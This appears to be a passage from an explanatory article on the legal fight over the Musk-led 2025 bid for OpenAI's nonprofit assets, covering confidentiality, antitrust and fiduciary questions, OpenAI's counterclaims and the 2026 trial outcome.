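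According to OpenAI, Musk's lawyer demanded confidential documents from the company in spring 2023, on the grounds that Musk was a former donor and director. By then Musk had founded xAI but not announced it. When OpenAI tried to place customary restrictions on his use of the documents, the lawyer allegedly said that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". If OpenAI's account is accurate, the board had a good reason to want written protections before it let Musk see its confidential records again.

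Competitors negotiating a merger usually protect their secrets with a "clean team", a group of outside lawyers and accountants who see the sensitive material and report only general conclusions to the buyer. The letter of intent offered no such safeguard. The need to protect its secrets was therefore a good reason for OpenAI to reject the letter as written, but a safer inspection could have resolved the objection.

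Musk and xAI had raised a similar concern about Microsoft. In November 2024 they asked the court to stop Microsoft and OpenAI from sharing directors or from benefiting from sensitive information that passed between their boards. Reid Hoffman had served on both boards, and a Microsoft employee had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

### Investors in both companies

In October 2024, before the 2025 bid, OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to fund five competitors, including xAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in Business Day's *OpenAI asks investors to avoid competitors, sources say* (2024). The request was unusual for the time. Clark pointed out in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that investors were increasingly backing several AI companies to spread their risk.

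Musk and xAI called the request an illegal boycott and asked for an injunction. Altman replied in a declaration that nobody had to avoid rivals to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI had told certain investors, who were to receive confidential information regularly, that they would lose access to it if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to the press reports because they were hearsay and xAI had not produced a declaration from any investor to confirm them. She also noted that xAI had not denied raising over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. She did not decide whether OpenAI's reasons for the restriction were sound.

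Fidelity, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in both companies. S&P Global (2024) lists them among the investors in OpenAI's October round, and xAI's announcement of its Series C that December includes all three. S&P Global's list doesn't include Valor or any other investment firm in the consortium. The list may be incomplete, but there is no sign that Valor owned part of OpenAI to balance its shares in xAI.

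OpenAI evidently did not regard every xAI shareholder as an enemy. Valor's stake might even have counted as passive by Altman's own test, since it was probably small and Gracias had no known seat on xAI's board. But Valor also joined xAI in a bid to take control of OpenAI, which is hard to call passive. Joining the bid gave the board a better reason for suspicion than the shares alone.

### What merger law would have asked

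Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". For a deal this large, buyers must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and then wait, usually thirty days. If the agencies ask for more information, the wait can last months. The bidders' plan to complete the purchase within thirty days of finishing their inspection was therefore optimistic.

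The agencies would have asked which products compete with ChatGPT and Grok, how large each company's share of that market was, and whether competition from Google, Anthropic and others could keep prices down and quality up after a merger. xAI was young and might have had a small market share, which would have helped the bidders, but regulators can also object when a leading company combines with a promising newcomer.

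Even if xAI and OpenAI had stayed separate, antitrust agencies could still have examined partial ownership under the 2023 merger guidelines. They consider whether an investor could influence a competitor, would have less reason to compete with it, or could see its confidential information. Section 8 of the Clayton Act also generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, so Musk would have had trouble running xAI while sitting on OpenAI's board.

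OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk and xAI of an "incipient" violation of antitrust law, on the theory that a fake bid would weaken OpenAI as a competitor. They didn't make the merger objection. If the bid was fake, regulators would have had no merger to examine, because the bidders never meant to buy OpenAI. But the antitrust risk was a sensible reason for caution if the bid was genuine, since OpenAI might have spent months on a deal that regulators then blocked, after xAI had already seen its financial records.

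### What the charity's directors had to weigh

The directors of a charity owe it care and loyalty, as the directors of a business do, but a charity has no shareholders, so their loyalty is to its purpose. When the board of an ordinary company decides to sell control, it must generally seek the best price for the shareholders. OpenAI's board had not decided to sell, and Nussbaum said its "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity.

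Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, agreed that the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but said it could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. The bidders' best reply to the conflict-of-interest argument builds on this point. Whatever Musk's or Valor's motives, Toberoff could still demand fair compensation for the charity, and OpenAI would still have to justify a valuation below the offer, as Chan Loui observed.

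Jonathan Macey, who teaches corporate law at Yale, said in a Reuters report in The Star that if OpenAI preferred to sell the assets to someone else for less, it would raise a concern about protecting the charity's beneficiaries. His argument applies to the planned restructuring, but it is weaker against a decision to keep the assets.

The bidders' interest in xAI also makes their price harder to interpret. A competitor might pay more than OpenAI was worth to anyone else because it could profit from merging the companies or holding OpenAI back. The charity could still have spent the extra money, but the offer would then be a poor guide to what its position was worth under independent owners, especially if the offer came without proof of funds.

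OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because a low valuation of the nonprofit's position would favour its other investors, whose money it needed. Altman was running the company as it tried to attract those investors, and he sat on the board that would approve the valuation. Calling the bidders competitors did not remove this conflict, and it gave OpenAI a convenient reason not to discuss the price.

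In her closing argument at the May 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets and still controlled the business, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On paper, that is about twice the bid, although the figure comes from a lawyer arguing for her client. It also reflects OpenAI's growth to a valuation of $852 billion by then. The directors could not have known that in February 2025, so the result doesn't show that they had valued the nonprofit correctly.

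Musk's promise of open, safety-focused AI should have mattered even more to a charity than the price. If the buyers would have served the mission better than OpenAI's own management, their shares in a competitor would have been a minor objection. But the letter of intent did not commit the buyers to that promise, and xAI's record gave the board little reason to trust it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk acknowledged at the trial that xAI, a for-profit company, had not open-sourced its most current models. He also testified that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

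Musk's offer to drop the bid if OpenAI remained a charity is better evidence that he meant what he said. But keeping OpenAI a charity would also have suited a competitor, because OpenAI said it needed the restructuring to raise money.

### The counterclaims

On 9 April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI in the lawsuit Musk had brought the previous August. It did not sue Valor or the other investors. OpenAI accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for compensation, punitive damages and an order against further interference.

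OpenAI's central allegation was that the bid was a sham. It pointed to the missing proof of financing and said that none of the investors had done due diligence. The missing proof is the stronger point, since buyers often do due diligence after a letter of intent.

The investors' names may have made up for some of the missing proof. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the offer seemed to have "more credible investors" behind it and that OpenAI might not be able to ignore it. Valor's part in the bid could have made the offer look more serious, though it also added another bidder with money in xAI.

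OpenAI also alleged that Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. That allegation became important in May 2025, when Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims. His lawyers argued that the law protects letters to regulators and communications with opposing counsel, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025).

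Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion on 12 August 2025. Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) reported that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's efforts to publicise the bid because they were too far removed from the courtroom. Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* reported that she found OpenAI's allegations legally sufficient to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so her ruling was not a finding that the bid was a sham.

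### The trial and the verdict

The trial that opened in Oakland in April 2026 was about Musk's claims. He had brought 26 in November 2024, but only two went to trial, according to Fortune (2026). One was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and the other was that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

On 30 April, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk about the bid and established that he had tried to buy the charity's assets together with several for-profit investors. This implied that Musk would have run OpenAI for profit, which was what he was accusing Altman of doing. OpenAI had made a similar argument in court in February 2025, saying that the bid undermined Musk's claim that nobody could transfer the charity's assets for private gain.

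Musk's lawyers had failed to object to a document during that cross-examination. Their mistake opened the way to much wider evidence about the bid, and the judge paused the trial to look into it, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*. The judge sent the jury home early so she could talk to the lawyers. The next day she said she would strike Birchall's testimony on the bid, so the trial did little to establish how the consortium had come together or whether it had the money.

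On 18 May the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines for his claims were two and three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, The Ringer (2026) reported.

The jury's verdict on the deadlines did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether the board had been right to refuse the bid. It also left open whether a charitable trust had ever existed, which the judge had called a "toss-up" in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California (The Decoder, 2026).

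The verdict did not cover OpenAI's counterclaims. On 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate Musk's antitrust claims, any counterclaims, and everything else without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). That is broad enough to include OpenAI's allegation that the bid was a sham, and no court appears to have ruled on that allegation since.
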